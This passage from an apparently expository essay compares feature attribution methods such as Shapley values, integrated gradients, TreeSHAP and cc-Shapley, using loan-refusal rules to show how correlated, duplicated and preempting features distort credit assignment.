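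We need an axiom such as *proportionality* to exclude Shapley values. It applies when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, and it requires credit in proportion to each feature's size. For the capped sum at (3, 1), this gives 3/4 and 1/4 directly. The axiom comes from problems in which several people invest in a project whose return depends on the total invested. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it seems more sensible there than for models, and that it doesn't suit investors who make different kinds of contribution. Proportionality is easier to justify for a lender that adds up penalty points, because the lender treats income and debts as the same kind of thing. But one point was enough for the applicant to be refused, and the axiom gives income credit for all three of its points.

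Integrated gradients also depend on how a program stores its features. Suppose the lender's program stores the square root of the income points and squares it before adding the debts. Every applicant gets the same result, but the straight path in the new units is curved in the old ones. Income's share falls from 0.75 to about 0.57, and the share for debts rises to 0.43. The rule about units does not prevent this, because it covers only conversions that multiply by a constant and shift the zero point. Shapley values stay at 1/2 because they use only the baseline and actual value of each feature.

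In one argument for integrated gradients, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider a function like *x*¹⁰⁰*y* and think it naive to divide the credit equally, as Shapley values do. Integrated gradients give *x* 100/101 of the credit, since the formula multiplies by *x* a hundred times. This argument has a similar problem when each feature can only be 0 or 1, because *x*¹⁰⁰*y* then has the same truth table as *xy*, for which integrated gradients give each feature 1/2. The difference comes entirely from fractional values that no applicant could have. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves doubt that any one attribution method is best for every purpose.

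### Saturation and baselines in image and language models

In the capped sum, the flat part of the path adds nothing to the scores, but real networks are rarely so flat. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) divided the path for an image classifier, Inception-v3, into a part where the output was still changing and a saturated part. The scores from the saturated part were noisier, and the full scores were more similar to them than to the scores from the rest of the path. Since the output hardly changes in the saturated part, the contributions there must sum to nearly zero, but they can still distort the scores of individual pixels.

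The review *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still recommends integration as the remedy for saturation, if the calculation uses enough steps. Ten equal steps are too few on the path to (3, 1). Only the first two points fall below the cap, so income scores 0.6 and debts 0.2, for a total of 0.8 instead of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check the total for this reason.

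*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) argues that in language models the whole integration path can lie in nearly flat regions, so that both plain and integrated gradients give too little credit to words that matter. It proposes adding second derivatives, which measure how the gradients change. These would help with the smooth loan rules, where the second derivative for income and debts together is −1 under the either-ground rule and +1 under the both-grounds rule, the same values as the interaction index. They would not help with the capped sum at (1, 1), which lies on a plateau where all the second derivatives are 0.

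*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports a different problem with language models. Its baseline is an input of all zeros, so the path begins with faint versions of the sentence that are unlike anything the model normally processes. The gradients there are large and dominate the total. In its example, the earliest words got far too much credit and obscured the decisive one, "Columbia". This single example doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

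*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compared three baselines on 500 photographs, using the ResNet18 classifier. It scored each method by adding and removing the pixels the method ranked highest and measuring how the output changed. Integrated gradients scored 0.156 with an all-zero image as the baseline, 0.272 with an image of average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph, so changing the baseline nearly doubled the score. The paper's own method, which uses a different path, varied only between 0.314 and 0.345.

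A baseline's results on one model may not carry over to another. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tested a modified form of integrated gradients on two classifiers, EVA-02 and ResNet101. Plain-coloured baselines mostly gave results close to those from black. Uniform random noise reduced the overlap between the highlighted pixels and the object by 31% on EVA-02, but gave the best overlap of any baseline on ResNet101.

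The tests are open to question because removing a pixel, like switching off a neuron, requires choosing a baseline value to replace it. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) finds that this choice can favour particular attribution methods on two widely used kinds of image classifier. It also proves that, even for a linear model, integrated gradients are among the best methods when removed pixels are replaced with zeros, but different methods are best when they are replaced with random noise.

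These tests also cannot tell us whether 3/4 and 1/4 is a better division than 1/2 and 1/2 for the capped sum at (3, 1), because the features are redundant and every ranking of them gets the same result. If we remove the features one at a time, the output stays at 1 after the first removal and falls to 0 after the second, whichever we remove first. If we start from the baseline and add features instead, the output reaches 1 as soon as we add either one.

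## Correlated and duplicated features

So far the redundancy has come from the lender's rule, but it can also come from the data, as with the annual and monthly salaries in the first section, where the rule used only the annual figure. Interventional Shapley values give the monthly figure no credit because the rule doesn't use it, while conditional Shapley values give it half the credit because anyone who knows it can predict the decision.

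### A correlated feature that the model ignores

Suppose a lender's risk score equals the applicant's income shortfall, *x*₁. The file also records a savings shortfall, *x*₂, which the model does not use. We standardise both features to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across all applicants. They are jointly Gaussian (they follow a two-dimensional bell curve), with correlation *r*. Our applicant has a value of 1 for each feature and therefore a score of 1. The average score is 0, so the attributions must divide a difference of 1 between the two features.

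The two methods disagree about only one coalition value, the expected score when we know the savings but not the income. The interventional method fills in the missing income from the whole population, whatever the savings are, and gets an average of 0. The conditional method fills in the income expected given the savings. For standardised Gaussian features, this is *r* times the value we know, so the expected score is *r*.

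| Known features | Interventional value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Income | 1 | 1 |
| Savings | 0 | *r* |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With the interventional values, income adds 1 whether it comes first or last, and savings add nothing, so their shares are 1 and 0. With the conditional values, income adds 1 when it comes first and 1 − *r* when it comes last, so its share is the average, 1 − *r*/2. Savings add *r* when they come first and nothing when they come last, so their share is *r*/2.

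If the correlation is 0.8, the conditional shares are 0.6 for income and 0.4 for savings. If the correlation is 1, each feature gets 1/2, and if it is 0, the methods agree.

At a correlation of 1, the conditional values are the same as the coalition values of the two-check rule. The interaction index, which is −*r* here, also matches that rule's −1. The conditional method therefore treats an exact copy as a case of overdetermination, because either figure is enough to know the score, even though only one of them produces it.

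If the model uses both features, correlation brings their conditional shares closer together. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a model that adds three features with weights of 1, 2 and 3, applied to a case in which each feature equals 1. The interventional shares are 1, 2 and 3 whatever the correlation. If only the second and third features are correlated, with correlation *r*, their conditional shares are 2 + *r*/2 and 3 − *r*/2, which both equal 2.5 when *r* is 1.

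### The objection to crediting unread features

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that conditional values confuse observing a feature with changing it. When we observe low savings, we also learn that income is probably low, so part of income's effect is credited to savings. To measure a feature's effect on the output, we should set it by hand and let the other features vary as they normally would. Income and savings may well have common causes in an applicant's life, but changing the savings figure in the file does not change the income figure. So we don't need to know how the features are related in the world, only that the inputs cause the output.

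SHAP's designers defined it with conditional values but used interventional ones as an approximation because they are easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues thought the approximation was right and the definition wrong, and they wanted to stop other researchers from changing the software to match the definition.

They also ran experiments on simulated Gaussian data and on smartphone recordings of people's movements. They used linear models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results, and in the simulations they set some weights to 0. The errors were much smaller for interventional values than for conditional ones. However, they took the correct score for a feature to be its weight times its distance from the average, which is the formula for the interventional value in a linear model. The experiments show that the software estimates interventional values well, but they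 could not have favoured conditional values.

Sundararajan and Najmi raise the same objection using a model that predicts diabetes progression from ten measurements of 442 patients. The fitted model used only three of the measurements, but conditional values also gave credit to the other seven.

They also found that conditional values can be very sensitive to the sample. Suppose our applicant is the only person in the lender's records who earns exactly $24,000 and the only one who owes exactly $26,000. Either figure then identifies a single record, which tells us the output. Whichever feature we add first gets all the credit, so averaging over the orders gives every feature an equal share, including any that the model ignores. The lender could avoid this by counting applicants with similar figures as matches, but the shares would then depend on how similar the figures had to be.

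### The objection to impossible inputs

Interventional values also have a drawback. To find that monthly salary does nothing, we have to run the model on files that combine one person's annual salary with another person's monthly salary. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, object that a model has learned nothing about such files, so its output for them may be meaningless. The "data manifold" is the region where real cases lie. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of an image classifier that tends to output "dog" whenever many pixels are black. If we represent missing pixels as black, the explanation for a real photograph of a dog will partly reflect this tendency.

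Frye and colleagues tested the objection on 10,000 artificial records with 20 features each. In a normal record, all 20 features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the 1% that were outliers, the first five features reflected the opposite value. They trained a model that detected the outliers perfectly, and counted an explanation as correct if the first five features had the five highest scores. Interventional values failed for about a quarter of the outliers with little noise and two-thirds with the most noise. Conditional values failed far less often.

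This happened because mixing two normal records can produce an outlier, so the calculation kept creating the outliers that the model was built to detect. The failure is real, but an outlier detector is an unusually hard case for interventional values because it is designed to react to strange combinations, whereas a linear risk score responds to them as it does to any other combination.

A second argument for conditional values is that two models which agree on all real cases should have the same explanation. Conditional values guarantee this because they use only real cases. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict who earned more than $50,000, then adjusted it with a penalty for depending on sex. The two versions made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. The interventional score for sex fell to zero, while the conditional scores stayed similar.

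Whether this guarantee is an advantage depends on why the other cases are missing. Suppose that every customer in the lender's records has either both a low income and high debts or neither. The two-check rule and the joint rule then refuse the same people. With either method, each ground gets the same share under both rules, and only the interventional interaction index still differs between them. It is negative for the two-check rule and positive for the joint rule because the calculation includes customers with only one of the two problems. The records contain no such customers, but our applicant could become one next year by paying off the debts, and the two rules would then treat that customer differently. By contrast, nobody can earn $45,000 a year at a steady $2,000 a month. The objection to impossible inputs is strong for combinations that cannot occur and much weaker for those that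 haven't occurred yet, and we can't tell from a correlation of 1 in the data which kind is missing.

In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) reject both interventional and conditional values, although Blöbaum and Minorics had helped write the 2019 defence of interventional values. They agree that off-manifold inputs distort explanations, but think that conditional values depend too heavily on the data's distribution. Their ManifoldShap method intervenes on features but runs the model only on inputs in the region of real data. It helps less with exact copies. If a file has a monthly figure of 1, the only permitted annual figure is also 1, so the monthly figure determines the output, and this unread copy again gets half the credit.

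### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues argue that the right method depends on what the attributions are for. Interventional values are *true to the model*, so they suit someone who wants to know how a particular model reached its output. Someone using a model to learn about the world should instead use conditional values, which are *true to the data* and spread credit over every feature that carries the relevant information.

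Their first test used records from LendingClub, a company that arranged loans between individuals, and a model that predicted default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by score and replaced up to ten of them, one at a time, with their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. They explain that this is expected of a model that is linear in the log odds of default, because a feature's interventional value is exactly the change that the replacement makes. The test also treats each column as something an applicant can change separately, although a real pay rise would change both the annual and the monthly income figures.

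For the second test, they used measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, chose 40 genes at random, and simulated a drug response by summing the activity of those 40 and adding noise. They then fitted a model with Lasso, which tends to keep only a few features from any correlated group. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional values did, because they also gave credit to genes correlated with the ones Lasso had kept.

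Interventional values also recovered more of the genes when the model was fitted with Elastic Net, a method related to Lasso that spreads weight across correlated features. The result was much the same as with conditional values, but fitting the model took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop.

The distinction settles much of the dispute, since Janzing and colleagues want to explain a program and the gene researcher wants to explain a disease. Impossible inputs remain a problem, even for people who want to explain a program. The distinction also leaves open what a lender should do when the file contains several copies of the same fact.

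### How copies change the ranking

Suppose a risk score adds 0.6 for our applicant's low income and 0.4 for high debts, and income and debts are uncorrelated. The file lists annual, monthly and weekly pay. With conditional values, any one of these pay figures is enough to determine the whole income effect, so the first one we add gets 0.6 and the other two get nothing. Each comes first in a third of the orders, so each gets an average attribution of 0.2. Debts still get 0.4 and now rank first, although income contributes more to the score.

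Here we can recover the income effect by adding up the three scores, but this doesn't work if the effect of income depends on debts, as it does under the loan rules. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) derive the general formulas for a feature, its exact copy and one other feature. Each of the two copies gets 1/3 of what it adds when it comes first, plus 1/6 of what it adds after the other feature. The other feature gets 1/3 of what it adds when it comes first, plus 2/3 of what it adds after the copies.

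The next table applies these formulas to the loan rules when the file lists both annual and monthly pay. We assume that low incomes and high debts are both rare, so the average customer is close to our all-clear baseline.

| Rule | Debts, with pay listed once | Debts, with pay listed twice | Both pay figures together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-check | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Joint | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

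Listing pay twice makes income look more important under the two-check rule and less important under the joint rule. With two pay figures, at least one is more likely to come before debts. When that happens, the credit goes to income under the two-check rule and to debts, which complete the pair, under the joint rule.

*What makes you unique?* (2021) reaches the same fractions for a different kind of score, which measures how much each variable helps identify a person in a set of records. Its example of near-copies is an email address and a mobile phone number.

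Copies can even push a necessary feature below optional ones. Catav, Ernst and colleagues (2020), in *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance*, consider an outcome that requires one feature together with at least one of two others. For example, a lender might refuse applicants who have a low income and either high debts or a recent default. If each problem affects half of all applicants independently, and we measure the information each feature gives about the decision, the Shapley values are 0.65 for income and 0.15 for each of the others. With three extra copies of the income figure, each copy scores 0.15 and the other two features rise to 0.18. Catav and colleagues point out that this penalises careful research, because a scientist who suspects one biological mechanism and measures many proteins connected with it will make each of those proteins look less important.

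An experiment in *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data* (2020) suggests that the problem also affects trained networks. Adding redundant features changed the SHAP scores considerably, and summing the scores of related features did not restore the original values. However, the experiment also added two pure-noise features and trained a new network, so the redundant features may not account for all of the change.

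A feature that is not in the model can have a similar effect on conditional values. Chen and colleagues used age, income, blood pressure and waist size from a health survey of 25,535 people to predict deaths within five years. When they added body mass index to the list of features to be explained, but not to the model, body mass index received credit and the scores of the other features fell.

### Which copy the model happens to use

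Interventional values give nothing to unread copies, so a lender can add any number of them to its files without changing the scores. The scores depend instead on which copies the model reads, and the data cannot settle that. After standardising, annual, monthly and weekly pay are the same number for every employee. Any three weights that add up to 0.6 therefore produce the same risk score for everyone. For our applicant, whose standardised figures are all 1, the interventional scores equal the weights:

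| Annual pay | Monthly pay | Weekly pay | Debts | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | Annual pay |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Debts |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | Monthly pay |
| −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Monthly and weekly pay |

In the last row, low annual pay appears to count in the applicant's favour. In every row, the conditional scores are 0.2 for each pay figure and 0.4 for debts.

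Which row we get depends on the fitting method. Lasso penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values. That sum is the same in the first three rows, so which of them we get depends on details of the program, such as the order of the columns. Elastic Net also penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is smallest when the weights are equal, so it gives the second row.

This is the simplest case of a general point that Frye and colleagues make. Whenever the features obey an exact relation, we can add a term to the model that is zero for every real input. The model's output on the data stays the same, but the interventional scores can change.

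Two lenders could therefore make identical decisions about every applicant and give different reasons, with each accurately describing its own program. An interventional score of 0.6 for annual pay shows that this lender's program uses annual pay, but not that annual pay predicts default better than monthly pay.

### Dropping a feature and retraining

Researchers often measure a feature's importance by removing it, training a new model without it, and recording how much accuracy falls. This is a but-for test of the training process, and it fails for duplicated features just as the ordinary but-for test fails for redundant causes. If a dataset contains both annual pay and monthly pay, removing either one leaves the new model just as accurate because it can use the other. Both features therefore score zero, although removing them together would make the model much less accurate.

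In a simulation, *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (2022) compared measures of importance on a feature and a copy of it with a little added noise. Dropping each feature and retraining the model gave almost no importance to either. Permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values and measures how much worse the predictions become, split the importance between the two. Two methods designed for scientific research gave each feature the full importance.

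Suppose training produced a model that reads only annual pay. If we raise the annual figure, the score changes and monthly pay does not take over as a backup, so annual pay passes the ordinary but-for test. But if the annual column had been missing during training, the new model would have used monthly pay instead. Monthly pay is therefore a preempted backup in the training process, like the high debts under the income-first rule. We find preemption if we want to explain why the lender has a program that refuses such applicants, but not if we take the program as given and want to explain the refusal. If training had spread the weight over both columns, neither would have preempted the other.

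Conditional Shapley values are closely related to retraining. Frye and colleagues used survey data on ten drugs to predict whether people had taken an eleventh, LSD. They trained a separate model on every possible subset of the ten, 1,024 in all, and calculated Shapley values from the models' accuracy. The results agreed with the conditional values for the single model that used all ten features. Frye and colleagues also show that the two should converge as a model's predicted probabilities approach the true ones. In a good model, conditional values therefore indicate how useful each feature would be to models trained on various subsets of the features. This is valuable to a researcher, but it doesn't describe the one program that refused our applicant.

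### Grouping the copies

The most direct way to deal with copies is to count them as one feature. In 1977, the game theorist Guillermo Owen published a version of Shapley's formula for players who belong to groups. It averages only over orders in which each group's members are consecutive. If the three pay figures form one group, the group gets 0.6 of the risk score and debts get 0.4. Under both the two-check rule and the joint rule, the pay group and the debts get 1/2 each, however many pay figures the file contains. Within the group, conditional values give each pay figure an equal share of the group's credit, while interventional values give nothing to copies the model doesn't use.

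Grouping requires someone to decide which features belong together. Kumar and colleagues observe that it isn't obvious when two statistically related features should count as separate players, and that the decision affects the scores. The decision is easy for annual and monthly pay, which record the same fact. Even if savings have a correlation of 0.8 with income, they are a different fact about the applicant, and a lender that grouped the two would hide which one its program used. A sensible rule is to group features by what they record rather than by how strongly they are correlated, although this doesn't help when a column's meaning is unclear.

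### Replacing the average

Several researchers have changed how the formula combines a feature's contributions. Catav and colleagues score each feature by the largest contribution it makes to any set of other features. Copies cannot dilute this score, because each copy still makes its full contribution to a set that contains no other copies. In their example with one necessary feature and two optional ones, the necessary feature scores 0.75 and the others score 0.25 each, with or without copies. These three scores add up to 1.25, more than the 0.95 that all the features contribute together, so we can't read them as shares.

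The largest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high, so taking a maximum can overstate a feature's importance when we estimate the contributions from data. In the simulation in *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance*, this method usually gave more than 5% of the total importance to a feature that should have had none when it used random forests, which combine many decision trees, but less than 5% when it used a more heavily randomised kind of tree. Catav and colleagues designed the score for scientists studying a whole population. They treat explaining one decision by one model, such as refusing a customer credit, as a different problem.

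*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) does the opposite and takes the smallest contribution, to find features that we can discard. In its example, a chain of three variables leads to an outcome, and each variable equals the one before it plus some noise. The first variable is useful only if we know neither of the others. Its contributions across the six orders are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, so its Shapley value is 1/3 although it is redundant. The second variable is also redundant and has a Shapley value of 5/6. The minimum is 0 for both and 1 for the third variable, the only one directly linked to the outcome.

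When features are exact copies, however, each one scores 0, as in the test that drops a feature and retrains the model. Someone who discarded every feature with a score of 0 would lose the income effect. Zheng and Raskutti assume that there is a single smallest set of features that predicts as well as all of them, which is false when two features are identical.

The method also assumes that if a feature adds nothing to one set of features, it adds nothing to any larger set. The paper proves this for statistical prediction under assumptions about the causal structure of the data. It also extends the method to the internal parts of neural networks, where the condition must follow from how the parts combine. The assumption fails for the joint rule with our all-clear baseline, where low income adds nothing by itself but adds 1 once high debts are present.

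For each ground, the maximum is 1 and the minimum is 0 under both the two-check rule and the joint rule, so, like the average, they can't be used to distinguish the two rules.

*WeightedSHAP* (Kwon and Zou, 2022) keeps an average but learns its weights from data, letting them depend on how many features come first. It gives up the requirement that the scores add up to the output, with the aim of ranking features correctly. In one of the paper's test cases, the output is 1.5 times the first feature plus the second, and the correlation is 0.6. If the features are 1 and −2, the output is −0.5. The first feature alone predicts 2.1 and the second alone predicts −3.8, so the first is closer. But the Shapley values are 2.7 and −3.2, which rank the second feature higher. Kwon and Zou found that such mistakes became more common as the correlation rose. With two features, the mistake can happen only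 if the average of the two single-feature predictions overshoots the full output. This cannot happen to our refused applicant, whose output of 1 is already the maximum.

With three pay figures, their criterion would not restore income to the top of the list either. It reveals the features in order of rank and adds up the prediction's remaining distance from the full output at each step, so a lower total is better. Starting with debts gives a total of 0.6, because one pay figure then completes the prediction. Starting with the three pay figures leaves a distance of 0.4 at each of the first three steps, for a total of 1.2. The criterion favours a list without repetition, which is useful for a summary, but it does not measure how much income mattered.

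The table compares these methods on the risk score, using the conditional coalition values.

| Method | Score for each pay figure | Score for debts | Sum of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Owen value | 0.2, or 0.6 for the group | 0.4 | 1 |
| Largest contribution | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| Smallest contribution (MinShap) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| WeightedSHAP | 0 to 0.6, depending on the weights | 0.4 | 0.4 to 2.2 |

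### Adding a causal graph

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, address a different problem with correlated features. In their main example, a doctor tests for diabetes by measuring the blood glucose of a patient who has eaten breakfast. Diabetes and carbohydrates both raise glucose. If we know glucose is high, a large breakfast makes diabetes less likely because it also explains the reading. Ordinary Shapley values therefore make a large breakfast appear to count against diabetes.

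In their solution, we observe the feature we want to score and set the features that form its context by intervention, using a graph of what causes what. If we set the glucose level by hand, we can no longer infer anything about diabetes from it, so breakfast has no effect on the prediction and scores 0.

We can apply Martin and Haufe's definition to a score that reads only annual pay, although they did not design the method for copies. Suppose the graph shows that annual pay determines monthly pay. If we set monthly pay by hand, annual pay is still free to vary, so observing it adds the full effect of 1. It also adds 1 by itself, so its attribution is 1. Monthly pay adds 1 by itself but nothing once we have set annual pay, so its attribution is 1/2. If the graph shows instead that monthly pay determines annual pay, each attribution is 1/2. The attributions thus depend on the direction of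 an arrow between two identical columns, which data on past applicants cannot reveal. To find the direction, the lender would have to look at how its system fills in the file.

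## When one sufficient feature forestalls another

Shapley values and integrated gradients give our applicant's high debts as much credit under the income-first rule as under the two-check rule, although the income-first program never read them. Changing the baseline doesn't help, because both methods use only the function a program computes, which is the same for the two rules.

### The same function, the same scores

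The argument has three premises:

1. A standard attribution depends only on the function the model computes, the actual input and the baseline.
2. The refusals under the two-check rule and the income-first rule have all three in common.
3. Both grounds caused the first refusal, but only the low income caused the second.

By the first two premises, the refusals must get the same scores. By the third, those scores can't describe the causes of both.

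A lender could also check debts first and close the file if they are too high. The function is still the same, but now the high debts alone caused the refusal. Scores of 1 for income and 0 for debts would be right for the income-first program and wrong for this one. Scores of 1/2 each are wrong for both programs, but they make sense for someone who considers the two orders equally likely, because each ground then has a probability of 1/2 of having caused the refusal.

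The third premise relies on the theories of causation we compared earlier, none of which counts the preempted backup as a cause. Experiments on ordinary judgements, discussed in the next section, suggest that people also discount it.

Sundararajan and colleagues turned the first premise into an axiom, *implementation invariance*, which requires two networks to have the same attributions if they give the same output for every input. They argued that many different sets of weights can produce the same function, and the random starting values can affect which set training arrives at, so an explanation that changed with those values would reflect something unimportant. This is a good reason to disregard differences between weights, but under the axiom we must also disregard whether the program read the applicant's debts.

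Giving up the axiom does not solve the problem. DeepLIFT violates it, as the capped sum shows. Suppose an applicant has three penalty points for income and one for debts. One network adds the points and caps the total at 1. A second network caps the income points at 1, adds the debt points, and caps the total again. Points are never negative, so the two networks give the same output for every applicant. In the first, the total rises from 0 to 4 while the output rises from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT gives income 3/4 and debts 1/4. In the second, the capped income and the debts each add 1 to a total of 2, so each gets 1/2. Neither network skips a check, so preemption cannot explain the difference in scores.

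### A method that depends on the tree

TreeSHAP, which Scott Lundberg and colleagues designed for models built from decision trees, is a more promising candidate. A decision tree checks one feature at a time, and the result determines which feature it checks next. The income-first rule is a tree with income at the top. If income is low, the tree ends in a refusal, and otherwise it checks debts.

When the *path-dependent* version of TreeSHAP reaches a split on a feature we have not fixed, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that went that way. Two trees that compute the same function can therefore give the same feature different scores.

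To see whether this helps, suppose that of 1,000 past applicants, 200 had low incomes, 100 had high debts and 80 had both. The table gives our applicant's scores for each rule, with the questions as column headings.

| Rule | Question at the top | Score for income | Score for debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either ground | Income | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Either ground | Debts | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Both grounds | Income | 0.56 | 0.36 |
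| Both grounds | Debts | 0.11 | 0.81 |

When either ground for refusal is enough, the order of the questions doesn't affect how credit is divided. If we fix only the low income or only the high debts, every reachable branch ends in a refusal, so the coalition value is 1 whatever the weights. Each ground therefore gets half of the 0.78 by which our applicant's output exceeds the average.

When refusal requires both grounds, the scores depend heavily on which question is at the top of the tree. They don't depend on it when one ground forestalls the other. Suppose we fix only the high debts. With income at the top, the method sends 20% of the weight down the low-income branch, because 200 of the 1,000 applicants had low incomes. With debts at the top, it sends 80% down that branch, because it reaches the income question only among people with high debts, and 80% of them had low incomes.

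The even split doesn't depend on trees either. As long as the coalition value is an average of the model's outputs, each sufficient ground alone fixes it at 1, because no value of the missing feature could prevent the refusal. Interventional and conditional Shapley values both work this way. To get a different split, we have to change the features, the quantity we average, or the weights on the orders.

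### Whether a model has an order of events

One could object that a trained model usually has no order of events. A logistic regression multiplies every feature by a weight and adds up the results, so it never rejects an application before taking the debts into account. If either ground is enough for such a model to reject the application, the rejection is overdetermined, and treating the grounds alike is not a mistake.

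This is correct for a single formula, but many decisions take several steps. A lender that pays for each credit report has a reason to apply its free checks first, and applicants who fail those never reach the scoring model. The face detector that Paul Viola and Michael Jones published in 2001 similarly runs a series of increasingly demanding tests on each part of an image and stops at the first failure. Attributions computed for the whole sequence as one function don't reflect the order of the steps.

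The objection is harder to answer for a decision tree. One computer may stop as soon as it reaches an answer, while another may evaluate every question at once because that is faster, and then select the answer. It seems odd that this difference should turn preemption into overdetermination when the lender hasn't changed its policy. We could reply that the lender still obtained both figures and was ready to act on either. A lender that never bought the credit report, by contrast, didn't have the debt figure at all. The case against implementation invariance is therefore stronger for steps that gather information than for the order of operations inside a processor.

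### Backup components in language models

Neural networks compute in order, since each layer works on the output of earlier ones. Kevin Wang and colleagues found what looked like preemption in GPT-2 small, an early language model. They gave it sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which it tends to complete with "Mary". Three of the model's attention heads, components that move information between words, did most of the copying of the name. When the researchers disabled all three, the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one fell by only 5%, because other heads that had contributed little before now copied the name.

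In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported a similar effect in a model with 7 billion parameters. When they removed one attention layer, a later one often made up for part of the loss. They called this the *Hydra effect*, after the monster that grew new heads. It occurred even though the model was trained without methods that switch off components at random, which might be expected to produce backups.

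Later work suggests that only some of this recovery is preemption, in which a forestalled backup takes over, and identifies two other mechanisms. Callum McDougall and colleagues studied a head in GPT-2 small that lowers the probability of a word the model is about to repeat. When the heads that promote the word are removed, this head has less to suppress, and the word recovers some of its lost probability. McDougall and colleagues estimated that this explained 39% of the recovery in one narrow task. In 2024, Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found recovery in several families of models, but it was incomplete and varied widely between prompts. Part of it came from a step that rescales the model's internal signal, so that removing one contribution makes the others larger.

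Contrary to Mueller's claim, disabling one component at a time will not find the preempting component if a backup fully replaces it. The GPT-2 result comes close to that case, since an experimenter who ignored effects of 5% or less would miss all three heads even after disabling them together.

Wang and colleagues had found the three heads another way, by changing one head's output while keeping the other heads frozen at their original activity, then measuring the change's direct effect on the answer. The backups could not respond, so the effect of the original heads became visible. Freezing the backups is the same step as holding fixed that Billy's rock did not hit.

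Mueller also recommends searching again after disabling the components already found, and injecting activity into components that are switched off. Injection would find both grounds under the income-first rule, because adding either one to an otherwise acceptable application leads to a refusal. But injection tests whether a ground is sufficient for refusal, so it can't be used to determine which ground caused our applicant's refusal.

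This work shows that one component inside a trained network can stand in for another. None of it concerns an applicant's income and debts, and it does not show that credit models process one ground for refusal and then suppress another.

### The Old Boys' Club Bank

Urbaniak and colleagues build preemption into an attribution score and try it on the Old Boys' Club Bank, their name for the bank that rejects women without checking their credit. The simplest version of the bank's rule has the same structure as the income-first rule. If half of all applicants are women and half have bad credit, independently of gender, then gender and credit each have a Shapley value of 0.125 for Alice, a woman with bad credit.

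A second version adds chance. The bank checks 20% of women and 90% of men, and rejects everyone it doesn't check. Men with good credit always pass and get the loan, but the bank still rejects 10% of women who pass. Men who fail get the loan 5% of the time. Alice applies, and the bank rejects her.

The method, *probabilistic causal impact*, scores her gender and credit by repeated simulation:

1. Draw the chance events, such as whether the bank would check a woman or a man.
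2. Choose at random whether to change gender, credit or both.
3. Half the time, hold the result of the credit check at its actual value. This is the witness.
4. Run the model once with the actual values of the chosen features and once with the alternatives. The draw counts towards each chosen feature if the first run ends in a rejection and the second in a loan.

The witness matters most in the 70% of draws in which the bank would check a man but not a woman. If we make Alice a man and hold nothing fixed, the bank checks her credit and nearly always rejects her, but she gets the loan if we hold fixed that she did not fail a credit check.

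| Method | Score for Alice's gender | Score for Alice's credit |
|---|---|---|
| Causal impact, with the witness | 0.263 | 0.199 |
| Causal impact, without the witness | 0.210 | 0.240 |
| Chance of a loan if only this feature changed | 0.045 | 0.180 |
| SHAP and Causal SHAP | 0.107 | 0.174 |
| Causal SHAP, with the check result as a third feature | 0.097 | 0.176 |

Gender ranks above credit only in the first row. SHAP and Causal SHAP agree in the fourth row because gender and credit do not affect each other. SHAP ranks credit higher because it makes more difference to the average applicant. Good credit raises the chance of a loan by 0.518 on average, and being a man by 0.383. Urbaniak and colleagues attribute the ranking to the correlation between bad credit and failing the check, but that can't be the whole explanation, since gender and credit are independent in their model and SHAP uses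 no other features here.

The fifth row tests whether SHAP does better with the same information as the witness. Plain SHAP then cannot be computed for Alice or for Bob, whom the bank checked and rejected for bad credit. It needs the average outcome for people with good credit who failed the check, and there are none. Causal SHAP can be computed for Alice but not for Bob.

This failure arises partly because the example defines the model as an average over applicants who could exist. A program that takes the check result as an input may return an answer for any combination of inputs. For the loan rule, we can treat two entries in the program's log, "refused on income" and "refused on debts", as the features of a final step that refuses the applicant if either entry is "yes". Under the two-check rule, both entries are "yes", and each has a Shapley value of 1/2 relative to a baseline where both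 are "no". Under the income-first rule, only the first entry is "yes", so its value is 1 and the other's is 0. We can therefore tell the cases apart by applying ordinary Shapley values to the results of the checks, but this requires the log and explains only the last step.

### What the impact scores measure

The paper's worked calculation of Alice's impact scores does not follow its main definition. That definition uses the same choice of features in both runs, so a draw in which we change only credit adds nothing to gender's score. The calculation averages the two runs separately and multiplies the results, which applies this reduction twice. Under the main definition, her scores are 0.394 and 0.298 instead of the published 0.263 and 0.199. The ratio between the two scores is the same, so the ranking does not change.

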